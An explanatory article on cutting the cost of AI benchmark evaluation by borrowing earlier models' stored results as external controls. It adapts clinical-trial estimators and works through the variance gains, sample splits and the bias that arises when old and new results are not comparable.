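# Using earlier models' benchmark results to evaluate a new AI model with fewer tests

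## What is being estimated, and why evaluators turn to old results

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To evaluate a model, a tester runs it on the collection and reports the average score. Every new model needs fresh runs, but the tester usually also has the scores of earlier models, often for each item. Statisticians have several methods for combining these scores with a small number of new measurements to get a more precise estimate than the new measurements alone would give. Many of these methods come from medicine, where researchers compare patients in a small trial with patients from earlier studies. Others come from survey sampling. An old result can either replace a new measurement or serve as a prediction that new measurements then correct. Replacing a measurement requires much stronger assumptions.

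### A bank of 10,000 items and money for 100 runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a new model's average score on a bank of 10,000 items. An item is one question or task, which a model passes (1) or fails (0). The evaluator can pay for only 100 runs, where a run is one attempt at one item. The evaluator also has a table of earlier models' results, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and possibly gaps where a model was never run on an item. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) sets up the problem this way.

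Without the table, the evaluator draws 100 items at random and reports the share that the model passes. If the true score is near 50%, the standard error of that share, roughly its typical distance from the truth over repeated draws, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 40% to 60%. That range is too wide for many comparisons people care about. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted composite of several benchmarks, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. Adding runs reduces the error slowly, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Four hundred runs bring the standard error to about 2.5 points, and reaching 1 point takes 2,000, even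 if the evaluator never draws the same item twice.

### What a full evaluation costs

An evaluator could afford many more than 100 runs on short multiple-choice questions, but agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, cost more and take longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a weighted average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per Intelligence Index task for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. At that price, the evaluator's 100 runs would cost $2,654 and the whole bank $265,400. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports a total cost of $8,708.20 for running one model through an earlier version of the index, which is smaller than the bank.

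Other suites have similar costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists about $9,500 for one evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and up to $2,829 for one on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with one attempt at each task. Running each task eight times to show how consistent the agents are would raise the total to roughly $320,000.

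The running example is exaggerated in one respect. The nine benchmarks Artificial Analysis now uses have between 40 and 3,000 items each, and the agentic ones are mostly near the lower end of that range. Banks of 10,000 or more tend to hold cheaper questions, such as the 12,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. But the cost of even cheap questions adds up when an organisation has hundreds of candidate models or training checkpoints to compare, which is the situation Wu and colleagues have in mind. Some questions also need a doctor or lawyer to grade the answers.

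Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This helps anyone retesting last year's capabilities, but it helps less with evaluating a new model at its highest setting, because the evaluator must pay current prices for frontier performance.

Results from earlier models continue to accumulate. Wu and colleagues compiled outcomes for more than 4,400 models on more than 21,500 questions. Hugging Face attributes part of the field's evaluation costs to groups that pay separately for overlapping evaluations, then publish a single accuracy figure without making the item-level outcomes available for others to use.

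### The precedent in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have faced this shortage for decades. One response is to borrow historical controls, which are patients who received the standard treatment in an earlier study. The literature on this goes back to a 1976 paper by Stuart Pocock, who set conditions for borrowing them. *Improving efficiency of inference in clinical trials with external control data* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a typical case. A hospital of traditional Chinese medicine ran a small randomised trial on infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, comparing a standard three-drug therapy with the same therapy plus traditional medicine. A Western-style hospital had separate records of patients who had all received the three drugs. Those records could make the estimate for the trial's control group more precise, but Li and colleagues warn that simply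 pooling the two sets of patients may bias the answer, because the populations differ. In AI evaluation, items correspond to patients, the new model to the new treatment, and an earlier model to the standard treatment.

### Three estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity that someone wants to estimate. The question "How good is the new model?" can refer to at least three estimands.

The *score on the fixed item bank* is the fraction of the bank's 10,000 items that the new model passes. Let z_j be 1 if the model passes item j and 0 if it fails, so that the score is θ = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_10,000) / 10,000. Wu and colleagues estimate this score and treat each z_j as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness is in which items are run. An evaluator who ran all 10,000 would know θ exactly. However, models answer with some randomness, so a second full run would give a slightly different θ. If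 that randomness is independent across items, the standard deviation of θ between full runs is at most half a percentage point.

The quantity being estimated can also be the expected score on all items of that kind, which treats the bank as a sample from a larger set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this generalized accuracy and calls the score on the fixed bank benchmark accuracy. At a 50% pass rate, running 100 of 10,000 items gives nearly the same standard error for both, 4.97 points for benchmark accuracy and 5 for generalized accuracy. The difference is large when the evaluator runs most or all of a small bank. Running every item in a 40-item bank leaves no sampling error in benchmark accuracy but a standard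 error of about 8 points in generalized accuracy.

Evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy. The usual standard error formula divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, which treats the items as a random draw from a larger set. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the same work, includes plots comparing models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. There, the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A table of old results covers every item in the bank and none outside it, so it provides much more direct evidence about the bank score than about generalized accuracy.

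Often a new model's score matters only in comparison with a baseline condition, such as an earlier model or people working without AI. In a clinical trial, the baseline condition is called the control arm. Each item then has two potential outcomes: Y₁, the score if the new model attempts it, and Y₀, the score under the baseline condition. Li and colleagues study the estimand τ = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1), the average difference over the units in the new study. Here D = 1 marks the new study, D = 0 marks the external data, and E(A | B) means the average of A where B holds. With two AI models, the evaluator can observe both potential outcomes of an item by running both models on it. With people this usually fails, because a participant who has solved a task with AI help cannot then solve it afresh without that help.

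Historical controls could help most when the evaluator compares the new model with a baseline. Suppose the evaluator splits the 100 runs, giving 50 items to the new model and 50 different items to an earlier one, and both pass about half. The standard error of the difference is 10 points. If the evaluator already has the earlier model's score on the whole bank from historical results, and trusts it, all 100 runs can go to the new model and the standard error falls to 5 points. The earlier model's runs in the split design are concurrent controls, made in the same study under the same conditions, while the stored results are external controls.

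Reports that a benchmark can shrink a hundredfold are usually about another target, the ranking of models, which can be correct even when the scores are quite inaccurate. Hugging Face cites reductions of 100 to 200 times on HELM, a suite of static questions, that kept nearly the same ranking, compared with 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks.

### Bias, variance and coverage

Suppose an evaluator skips the new runs and reports the latest earlier model's bank score, 50%, as the new model's score. Variance measures how much an estimate would scatter if the evaluator repeated the sampling. Here it is zero because nothing is sampled. Bias is the estimate's average over repetitions minus the true value. If the new model would score 58%, the bias is −8 points.

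Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, puts the two on one scale. The stored score has a mean squared error of 0 + 8² = 64 squared points. The random sample of 100 items has no bias and a variance of about 5² = 25, so it is the better estimate. If the new model had scored 53%, the stored score's mean squared error would have been 9, making it the better estimate. The stored score is better when it is within about 5 points of the new model's true score, but the evaluator cannot tell from the old data alone whether it is.

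A confidence interval is a range computed from the data to contain the true value with a stated frequency, and its coverage is how often it actually does. Wu and colleagues define coverage over repeated runs of the evaluation procedure. If the evaluator repeatedly drew 100 items and computed a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals should contain θ. An interval of 50% ± 2 points around the stored score would look precise, but with the true score at 58%, its coverage would be zero.

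Most methods for external controls adjust for covariates, which are facts about each item recorded before anyone runs the new model, such as its subject, its length or the share of earlier models that passed it. A propensity score is the probability of belonging to a particular group, given the covariates. Li and colleagues use two propensity scores. The treatment propensity score is the probability that a unit in the new study receives the new treatment, here the new model, and the evaluator often sets it by design. The selection propensity score is the probability that a record comes from the new study rather than the external data. For example, if the new study has 100 records, 60 of them on hard items, and the external data has 900, 300 of them on hard items, the selection propensity score is 60/360, or about 0.17, for hard items and 40/640, or about 0.06, for easy ones. Evaluators can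 use these scores to weight the external records so that their mix of difficulty matches the new study's.

### Two exchangeability assumptions

Adjusting for covariates corrects only for differences that the covariates record. Beyond those, the evaluator has to assume that old and new results are exchangeable. This assumption has two versions, which have very different consequences. Below, X denotes an item's covariates and Y denotes the stored score of an earlier model.

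- *Mean exchangeability:* E(Y₀ | X, D = 0) = E(Y₀ | X, D = 1). Given the covariates, the baseline condition has the same expected outcome in the old data as in the new study. If an earlier model passed 70% of easy items and 30% of hard ones when someone tested it last year, it would do the same in this year's study.
- *Cross-model exchangeability:* E(Y₁ | X, D = 1) = E(Y | X, D = 0). Given the covariates, the new model has the same expected score as the earlier models. It too would pass 70% of easy items and 30% of hard ones.

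Li and colleagues assume only mean exchangeability, which restricts the baseline but not the new treatment. Even this assumption can fail, because testers measure the same model differently. In *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected four scores for a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on GPQA Diamond: 65.2% from its developers, 55.7% from the research group Epoch AI, 40.2% from Artificial Analysis and 59.1% in their own replication. They attribute the spread to randomness in the model's answers and the small size of benchmarks. With 198 questions, though, chance alone would seldom separate two scores by more than about 10 points, so the testers' prompts, output limits or grading probably differed as well. An evaluator who took the baseline from one of these testers and measured the new model using another's methods could see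 a difference of 25 points between two identical models. The assumption can also fail when the questions change. In version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, with a refined set of 1,000 questions, and dropped the questions that models had saturated from another benchmark, so averages stored before the change describe a different set of questions.

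Li and colleagues point out that researchers can at least check mean exchangeability if the new study includes some concurrent controls. They can compare these with the external controls at the same covariate values. In the running example, this means using a few of the 100 runs on the earlier model.

Past baseline results, however trustworthy, inform only the baseline side of a comparison. Using them to estimate the new model's score requires assuming cross-model exchangeability, which is odd for a model whose abilities are still unknown. If the earlier models are also the baseline and both assumptions hold, the average of Y₁ equals the average of Y₀ at every value of X, so the evaluator has assumed that τ is zero before running any items.

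An evaluator can also use old results to forecast each z_j, since items that most earlier models failed will often be hard for the new one. The evaluator then runs the new model on items drawn with known probabilities and uses the results to correct the average forecast. This approach is called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), and the method of Wu and colleagues belongs to this family. Their coverage guarantee holds for large samples even if the forecasts are wrong, but poor forecasts make the interval wider.

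## Theory: how past baseline results make a comparison more precise

When evaluators compare a new model with a baseline, both models' scores have sampling noise. Old baseline results can reduce the noise in the baseline's score, but not in the new model's. Li and colleagues calculated the largest possible reduction and constructed an estimator that achieves it in large samples. They wrote about clinical trials, and nobody appears to have published an application of their estimator to AI benchmark scores, so applying their results to benchmark items and models is an inference from the trial literature. Other AI evaluation designs do use related theory. Dong and colleagues use it to draw on other models' signals as auxiliary data, and *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) derives the smallest achievable variance when evaluators treat scoring as filling in a large, incomplete array of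 results.

### The records and the assumptions

The estimator takes as input a table with one record per patient or, in an AI evaluation, one per run of a model on an item. Each record has the form (Y, X, T, D), and three further quantities describe how the records were generated.

| Symbol | In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Y | the patient's outcome | the score on the item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail |
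| X | facts about the patient before treatment | item features and test settings |
| T | 1 for the new treatment, 0 for the standard one | 1 for the new model, 0 for the baseline |
| D | 1 for the trial, 0 for external data | 1 for the new study, 0 for stored results |
| p(X) | treatment propensity score | chance that an item in the new study goes to the new model |
| π(X) | selection propensity score | chance that a record comes from the new study |
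| q | trial's share of all records | new study's share of all records |

Every external record has T = 0, because the new model did not exist when someone collected it.

For a benchmark, X would include each item's subject, length and format, along with settings such as the prompt, tools, output limit and grader. Evaluators can adjust only for what both sources recorded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers studies of how access to AI changes people's performance, warns that researchers often under-report model versions, prompts and settings. Adjustment can be impossible even with complete records. Suppose every old run had an output limit of 32,000 tokens and every new run has 128,000. Then no old record resembles any new one unless the evaluator leaves the limit out of X, which means assuming that it makes no difference. *A Causal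 Inference Framework for Leveraging External Controls in Hybrid Trials* (Valancius, Pang and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that there is nothing to gain from borrowing when covariates completely separate the two sources.

Li and colleagues make three assumptions.

- *Consistency.* The recorded Y is the potential outcome for the condition that the record names: Y₁ if T = 1 and Y₀ if T = 0. A silent update to the earlier model between the old runs and the new ones would break this. So would people in a "no AI" group who use a chatbot anyway.
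- *Strong ignorability.* Within the new study, and given X, the choice of condition for each item has nothing to do with how either condition would score on it. Every kind of item must also have some chance of going to either. Assigning items at random satisfies both requirements.
- *Mean exchangeability.* Once X is the same, the baseline has the same expected score in both sources.

An evaluator can ensure ignorability by how they design the study, but mean exchangeability depends on how someone else collected the old data. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes two ways the sources can differ. Covariate shift is a difference in X, such as a larger share of easy items in the old data. Outcome drift is a difference in baseline outcomes that remains after matching on X. The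 estimator corrects for covariate shift, while mean exchangeability is in effect the assumption that there is no outcome drift.

### The estimate from the new study alone

Without any external data, the evaluator could subtract the baseline's pass rate from the new model's. But a random split may happen to give one side more of the easy items, and some adjustment for this makes the estimate more precise. The evaluator fits two outcome models, m₁(X) and m₀(X), which predict the score of the new model and of the baseline from an item's covariates. The residuals R₁ = Y − m₁(X) and R₀ = Y − m₀(X) are the prediction errors. The trial-only estimate is the average, over all records in the new study, of

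m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T·R₁/p(X) − (1 − T)·R₀/(1 − p(X)).

The first two terms are the predicted difference on that item. The remaining terms correct it using the prediction errors on items the evaluator ran. Dividing by the probabilities gives each observed error extra weight to account for the errors that weren't observed. If half the items went to each side, each observed error counts twice.

This adjustment alone can save many runs. In simulations from *Designing Efficient Hybrid and Single-Arm Trials* (Gao, Zhang and Yang, 2025), a trial with an even split needed 256 patients when the analysts compared raw averages and 157 when they adjusted for covariates. Neither analysis used external patients. A fair test of external controls therefore measures how much they improve on the adjusted estimate.

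To find out whether any method could do better still, statisticians use influence functions. An influence function measures how far a single record moves an estimate. Its standard deviation across records, divided by the square root of the number of records, gives the estimate's standard error in large samples. The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance, and that variance is the efficiency bound, which no well-behaved estimator can beat under the same assumptions. For the new study alone it is

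(D/q)·{m₁(X) − m₀(X) − τ + T·R₁/p(X) − (1 − T)·R₀/(1 − p(X))},

where τ is the average difference that the evaluator wants to know. External records have D = 0, so they contribute nothing.

### Adding the external controls

If mean exchangeability holds, the external records carry information about m₀(X), and the bound falls. Li and colleagues show that the efficient influence function becomes

(1/q)·[D·{m₁(X) − m₀(X) − τ} + D·T·R₁/p(X) − W·R₀].

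The terms for the predicted difference and for the new model's errors are the same as before. The change is in the baseline errors, which now come from both sources with the weight

W = π(X)·[D(1 − T) + (1 − D)·r(X)] / [π(X)(1 − p(X)) + (1 − π(X))·r(X)].

The ratio r(X) is the variance of baseline scores in the new study divided by their variance in the external data, at the same X. Including r(X) gives more weight to the less noisy source. For pass/fail scores, r(X) equals 1 because mean exchangeability makes the probability of passing, m, the same in both sources, so the variance, m(1 − m), is also the same.

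To compute the full-data estimate, an evaluator would:

1. fit m₁(X) on the new model's runs, and m₀(X) on all baseline records, old and new;
2. take p(X) from the design of the study, estimate π(X) by predicting from X which source a record came from, and set r(X) to 1 for pass/fail scores;
3. average the predicted difference m₁(X) − m₀(X) over the items in the new study;
4. add the correction from the new model's errors, as in the trial-only estimate;
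5. subtract the correction from the baseline errors, weighted by W.

Suppose, as before, that the new study has 100 items, 60 of them hard, and that the external data has 900 records, 300 of them on hard items. The baseline model passes 30% of hard items and 70% of easy ones in both sources, so its true average on the new study's mix is 46%. Half of each kind of item goes to the baseline, which gives 30 hard and 20 easy concurrent controls. Pooling all 950 baseline records without weights gives a pass rate of 56%, because most of the external items are easy. The formula gives each hard baseline record a weight of 2/11 and each easy one 2/31. The weights add up to 60 for the 330 hard records and 40 for the 620 easy ones, which matches the new study's mix, so the weighted pass rate is 46%.

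### Double robustness and local efficiency

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. Under the three assumptions, the full-data estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either the outcome models or both propensity score models are correct.

In the example, suppose the evaluator's baseline outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 56% for every item. Its errors average −26 points on hard items and +14 on easy ones. With correct weights, these average about −10 points overall, which corrects the baseline estimate to 46%. Suppose instead that the outcome model is correct and the selection model ignores difficulty. The predictions already average 46% over the new study's items, and their errors average zero at each level of difficulty, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both models ignore difficulty, the estimate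 is 56%. A new model that passes 50% of hard items and 90% of easy ones, for a true average of 66%, would then appear to lead the baseline by 10 points instead of 20.

The estimator is locally efficient, meaning that its large-sample variance reaches the efficiency bound when all the working models are correct, including the one for r(X). If the model for r(X) is wrong, the estimate is less precise but not biased. Evaluators can also use machine learning for the working models. Li and colleagues state that inference remains valid if the errors in those models shrink at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of records.

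Double robustness does not prevent bias when mean exchangeability is false. Suppose the old runs used a tighter output limit, which lowered the baseline's pass rate by 10 points at every level of difficulty, and nobody recorded the limit. The working models could describe the pooled records perfectly, yet the estimate would still understate the baseline's pass rate and overstate the new model's lead. More data of the same kind would not help, because when the causal assumptions fail, as Valancius and colleagues point out, nobody can compute the effect even from infinite data. The bias is no larger than the largest gap between the two sources at any value of X. In synthetic experiments, *Beyond Exchangeability* (2026) finds that this estimator's bias grows and its coverage worsens as the gap widens.

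### How far the variance can fall

Li and colleagues give the drop in the efficiency bound as

E[{1/(1 − p(X)) − 1/(1 − p(X) + h(X)·r(X)·(1 − q)/q)}·V₁(X)/q | D = 1],

where V₁(X) is the variance of baseline scores in the new study at X, and h(X) is how common X is in the external data relative to the new study. Dividing the drop by the total number of records turns it into a drop in the estimate's variance. The term 1 − p(X) represents the concurrent controls, and the term added to it represents the external ones. When both sources have the same mix of covariates, and p, r and V₁ do not vary with X, the formula simplifies. With n_c concurrent and n_e external controls, the baseline's contribution to the variance falls from V₁/n_c to V₁/(n_c + r·n_e). For pass/fail outcomes, each external control is then worth as much as a concurrent one.

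Suppose there are 100 new runs, split evenly, and 400 external controls. Assume that scores have variance 0.25, the maximum for a pass/fail score, that the covariates have the same distribution in both sources, and that the new model's advantage is the same on every kind of item. With the new study alone, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.25/50 + 0.25/50 = 0.0100, so the standard error is 0.100, or 10 percentage points. Adding the external controls reduces the variance by 44%, to 0.25/50 + 0.25/450 = 0.0056, and the standard error to 0.0745. An evaluator without external controls would need 180 runs to get the same precision. *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Hybrid Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Yang and Wang, 2026) has a formula for pass/fail outcomes that gives the same standard error, although it is for a simpler estimator that only reweights the records.

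With an even split, external controls can cut the variance by no more than 50%. The new model's 50 runs contribute half of the original variance, and as Valancius and colleagues note, external controls provide no information about outcomes under the new treatment, because none of them received it. The benefit of adding more external controls therefore shrinks quickly. In this example, 50 external controls cut the variance by 25%, 100 by 33%, 400 by 44% and 4,000 by 49%.

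External records also help less when they overlap less with the new study. Suppose half of the new study's items are long agentic tasks and the 400 external records contain none. The evaluator then has only 25 concurrent controls for the agentic half, and the standard error rises from 0.0745 to about 0.087. Zhu, Yang and Wang studied less extreme mismatches for a planned lung cancer trial, in which three patients would receive the new treatment for each one who received the standard treatment. They measured overlap on a scale where 1 means that patients in the two sources have identical distributions of the selection propensity score. With 300 external controls, the trial needed 140 patients at an overlap of 1, 176 at 0.90 and 220 at 0.80. Without external controls, it needed 428. Lowering the overlap from 1 to 0.90 therefore lost only about an eighth of the reduction in trial size, and even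 at 0.80 the trial was about half the size it would have been without external controls. Planners have to guess the overlap before they recruit anyone, and if they guess too high, the trial will be too small.

Less noisy external data makes little difference here. Suppose the old results average eight attempts at each item, while the new study makes one. If differences between items account for 0.15 of the total variance of 0.25, and chance variation between attempts accounts for the other 0.10, averaging lowers the external variance to about 0.16. Each external record then provides as much information as about 1.5 concurrent controls, but the standard error only falls from 0.0745 to 0.0733, because the 400 external controls had already removed most of the baseline's noise.

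The worked example leaves out the variance that arises because the new model's advantage differs across kinds of items. If the new model leads by 40 points on half the items and ties on the rest, chance differences in which items enter the new study add 0.04/100 = 0.0004 to each variance. External controls cannot reduce this part because they provide no data on how the new model would have performed.

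### Dividing the runs between the two models

Once the old data supplies most of the baseline, it is wasteful to use half the available runs for more baseline data. The table shows the effect of moving runs from the baseline to the new model, under the same assumptions. All figures except the numbers of runs are in percentage points. The last column gives the smallest observed gap between the new baseline runs and the old data that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

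| Runs on new model | Runs on baseline | Standard error, new study alone | Standard error with 400 external controls | Gap needed to detect a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 75 | 25 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 31 |
| 100 | 0 | no estimate | 5.6 | no check |

With external controls, the standard error falls from 0.0745 for an even split to about 0.058 when 90 of the 100 runs go to the new model, and to about 0.056 when all 100 do. At the usual 5% significance level, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The detectable difference is therefore 28 points for an even split without external controls, 21 points for an even split with them, and 16 points when the new model gets 90 or all 100 runs. This is a large improvement, but the comparison still can't reliably separate models a few points apart.

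Under these assumptions, the comparison is most precise when the new model and the baseline have equal numbers of records, counting external controls as baseline records. The new model should therefore get half the total of new runs and external controls, or all the new runs if there are fewer than that. With 100 new runs and 400 external controls, all 100 runs should go to the new model. With only 40 external controls, the best split is 70 runs on the new model and 30 on the baseline, which gives a standard error of 8.5 points.

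The trial literature has the same pattern. In the lung cancer calculation by Zhu, Yang and Wang, an even split needed the fewest patients of the three splits they considered when there were no external controls, at 318 compared with 428 for a 3:1 split. With 300 external controls at an overlap of 0.90, the order reversed, and the even split needed 216 patients while the 3:1 split needed 176. Gao and colleagues show that with 1,000 external controls, the required number of patients fell steadily from 83 to 46 as the share on the new treatment rose from 50% to 90%. When external data was scarce, with 60 controls drawn from a somewhat different population, the number fell from 126 to 116 at a share of 70%, then rose to 153 at 90%.

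Medical researchers call a design with no concurrent controls a single-arm trial. Li and colleagues show that their estimator still works in this case if every kind of item given to the new model also appears in the external data. Setting p(X) = 1 removes the concurrent controls from the formula. The external data can also cover many kinds of items that the new study lacks.

More runs of the new model then cannot raise precision beyond a certain limit. By a condition that Gao and colleagues derived, the evaluator in the worked example needs more than 196 external controls to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power, however many times they run the new model. Detecting a 5-point difference takes more than 785, so 400 would not be enough.

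The bigger drawback of the single-arm design is that the evaluator has to assume the groups are comparable. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* that randomisation guarantees this by design, and that it may be a single-arm trial's strongest assumption. Zhu, Izem and colleagues give two reasons to keep some randomised controls. These controls allow an analysis that uses only the new study, which stays valid however flawed the old data are, and they can reveal a mismatch between the old and new data.

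Ten baseline runs allow both an estimate from the new study alone and a check for mismatches with past baseline results, but both are weak. The estimate has a standard error of nearly 17 points, and the check would miss most mismatches smaller than 31 points. Keeping 25 baseline runs makes the final confidence interval about 12% wider than in the single-arm design, and the check still detects only large mismatches.

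AI evaluators, unlike trial statisticians, can rerun the old model on items for which they already have its results and compare the old and new scores item by item. If an unchanged model's result flips on 10% of items between runs, ten such reruns estimate the gap between old and new scores with a standard error of 10 points. Comparing ten fresh items with the 400 external records as a whole gives a standard error of 16 points. A small set of concurrent controls is therefore more useful for benchmarks than for patients, and rerunning old items would be a reasonable way to use the ten runs.

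### When the old model's results are already complete

An evaluator who trusts a complete set of the earlier model's results can give all 100 runs to the new model. As in the earlier example, this brings the standard error to 5 points, compared with 5.6 with 400 external controls. The baseline then has no sampling error, so results from additional earlier models cannot make it more precise. Weights and outcome models for the baseline don't add precision either, because subtracting the stored average from the new model's pass rate is just as precise. To go below 5 points, the evaluator has to run the new model more often or use the old results to predict the new model's score on each item.

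Li and colleagues' estimator is therefore most useful when baseline results are expensive or incomplete. The clearest example is a baseline of people working without AI, because each new participant costs money and nobody has a stored result for every person and task. Another example is an earlier model that its developer withdrew after outside testers had run it on only part of a bank.

The closest published designs in AI come from medicine and use different estimators. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers models that flag high-risk patients for further care, such as an MRI scan. If an old and a new model both flag a patient, she would get the same scan whichever model the hospital used. Results for such patients in the old model's trial can therefore be reused instead of recruiting new patients of that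 kind, and the new trial concentrates on patients whom only the new model flags. In a simulation of breast cancer screening, the old model also flagged 46.6% of the new model's high-risk group, and 9,503 of the 20,392 patients needed for a conventional trial could come from the earlier trial. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which an earlier trial can bound or estimate the effect of an updated model without new patients.

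Nercessian and colleagues reuse treated patients as well as controls, which requires a stronger assumption than mean exchangeability for the baseline. The assumption is plausible in their setting because both models lead to the same scan. The researchers can also run the new model cheaply on old patients' records, so they know where the two models agree before they recruit anyone. For a benchmark, the nearest equivalent is expert grading. If a doctor or lawyer has already graded an old model's answer and the new model gives exactly the same answer, the evaluator can reuse the grade, but only after paying to run the new model.

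## Theory: the bias when old and new results are not comparable

Suppose a newer test harness, the software that gives a model its items and collects the answers, would raise the baseline model's score by several points. Mean exchangeability then fails, and some of those points are added to the estimate of the new model's lead. Li and colleagues derived a formula for how many, which evaluators can use to calculate how large a mismatch must be before borrowing does more harm than good. A check on the new data would usually miss a mismatch only just that large.

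### How much of the gap reaches the estimate

At each value of the covariates X, the gap between the new and old baseline means is

b(X) = E(Y₀ | X, D = 1) − E(Y₀ | X, D = 0).

Mean exchangeability is the assumption that b(X) is zero everywhere. A positive b(X) means the baseline would do better in the new study than it did in the old data.

To see where the gap goes, take all the items at one value of X. The full-data estimator starts from the prediction m₀(X), then adds a weighted average of the baseline errors, Y − m₀(X). The prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and what remains is a weighted average of the baseline scores themselves. Concurrent controls have a total weight proportional to π(X)(1 − p(X)), and external controls a total weight proportional to (1 − π(X))·r(X). The external share is therefore

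ω(X) = (1 − π(X))·r(X) / [π(X)(1 − p(X)) + (1 − π(X))·r(X)].

As the data grow, the estimated baseline score at X approaches the true new-study mean minus ω(X)·b(X). The evaluator subtracts this from the new model's score, so a baseline that is too low becomes a lead that is too large. Averaging over the items in the new study gives the asymptotic bias:

Λ = E[ω(X)·b(X) | D = 1].

Li and colleagues write the same quantity as an average over all records. When the weights are correct, m₀(X) cancels out of the bias, so a better outcome model cannot remove it.

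Since ω(X) lies between 0 and 1, the earlier limit follows: if |b(X)| never exceeds B, neither does |Λ|. Li and colleagues conclude that weak differences between the sources would not negate an analysis, although large ones can. The limit is useful only if one can put a number on B, and with plentiful old data the bias can come close to B. In the even-split example, with 50 concurrent and 400 external controls, ω is 400/450, so 89% of a constant gap passes into the estimate. If 90 of the 100 new runs go to the new model, the share is 400/410, or 98%. In a single-arm design it is 100%.

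A gap can also affect only some kinds of items. In the earlier example with 60 hard and 40 easy items, the external share was 10/11 on hard items. If a longer output limit would raise the baseline by 10 points on hard items only, the new model's lead is overestimated by 0.6 × (10/11) × 10 = 5.5 points. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel, but an evaluator has no reason to expect this.

### The break-even gap

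Borrowing lowers the variance and adds a squared bias. For pass/fail scores with a constant gap b, the two effects on mean squared error are equal when

b = √(V₁/n_c + V₁/n_e),

where V₁ is the variance of baseline scores, n_c the number of concurrent controls and n_e the number of external ones. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the difference between the new baseline runs and the old data, a coincidence that matters below.

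With 50 concurrent and 400 external controls, the break-even gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/400) = 0.075, or 7.5 points. The bias is then 6.7 points and the standard error 7.5, which together give a root mean squared error of 10 points, the same as from the new study alone. However, a confidence interval from the new study alone covers the true difference 95% of the time, while the interval with borrowing covers it only about 85% of the time because it is narrower and has the wrong centre.

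The table gives the same calculation for other gaps, in percentage points except where marked. Without borrowing, the typical error is 10.0 points and the coverage is 95% in every row. The last column gives the chance that a comparison of the 50 new baseline runs with the 400 old ones is significant at the 5% level.

| True gap | Bias | Typical error (root mean squared) | Coverage of the 95% interval | Chance of detecting the gap |
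|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 95% | 5% (false alarm) |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 91% | 10% |
| 7.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 85% | 17% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 78% | 27% |
| 15 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 57% | 52% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 34% | 76% |

Borrowing can therefore help a small study despite a fair amount of mismatch, but larger studies tolerate less, because scaling up all the data shrinks the standard error but not the bias. With ten times the data (1,000 new runs, split evenly, and 4,000 external controls), the break-even gap falls to about 2.4 points. A gap of 7.5 points, which was harmless on average in the small study, would now more than double the typical error, from 3.2 to 7.1 points, and reduce coverage to about 19%.

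Collecting more old data without more new data also moves ω closer to 1. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, advise medical researchers to consider discounting historical patients more heavily when they greatly outnumber the current controls. The imbalance can be extreme for benchmarks, where a stored table can easily hold a hundred times as many results as a new study.

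### Testing for a mismatch first

A natural safeguard, called test-then-pool, is to compare the new baseline runs with the old results and borrow the old data only if the difference is not statistically significant. In the even-split example, the test detects a gap of 7.5 points only about 17% of the time.

A larger study does not solve this problem, because the break-even gap always equals one standard error of the comparison the test uses. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference of that size only 17% of the time. The study with 1,000 new runs would detect a 7.5-point gap 89% of the time, but it would detect its own break-even gap of 2.4 points only 17% of the time, the same rate at which the small study detects a 7.5-point gap.

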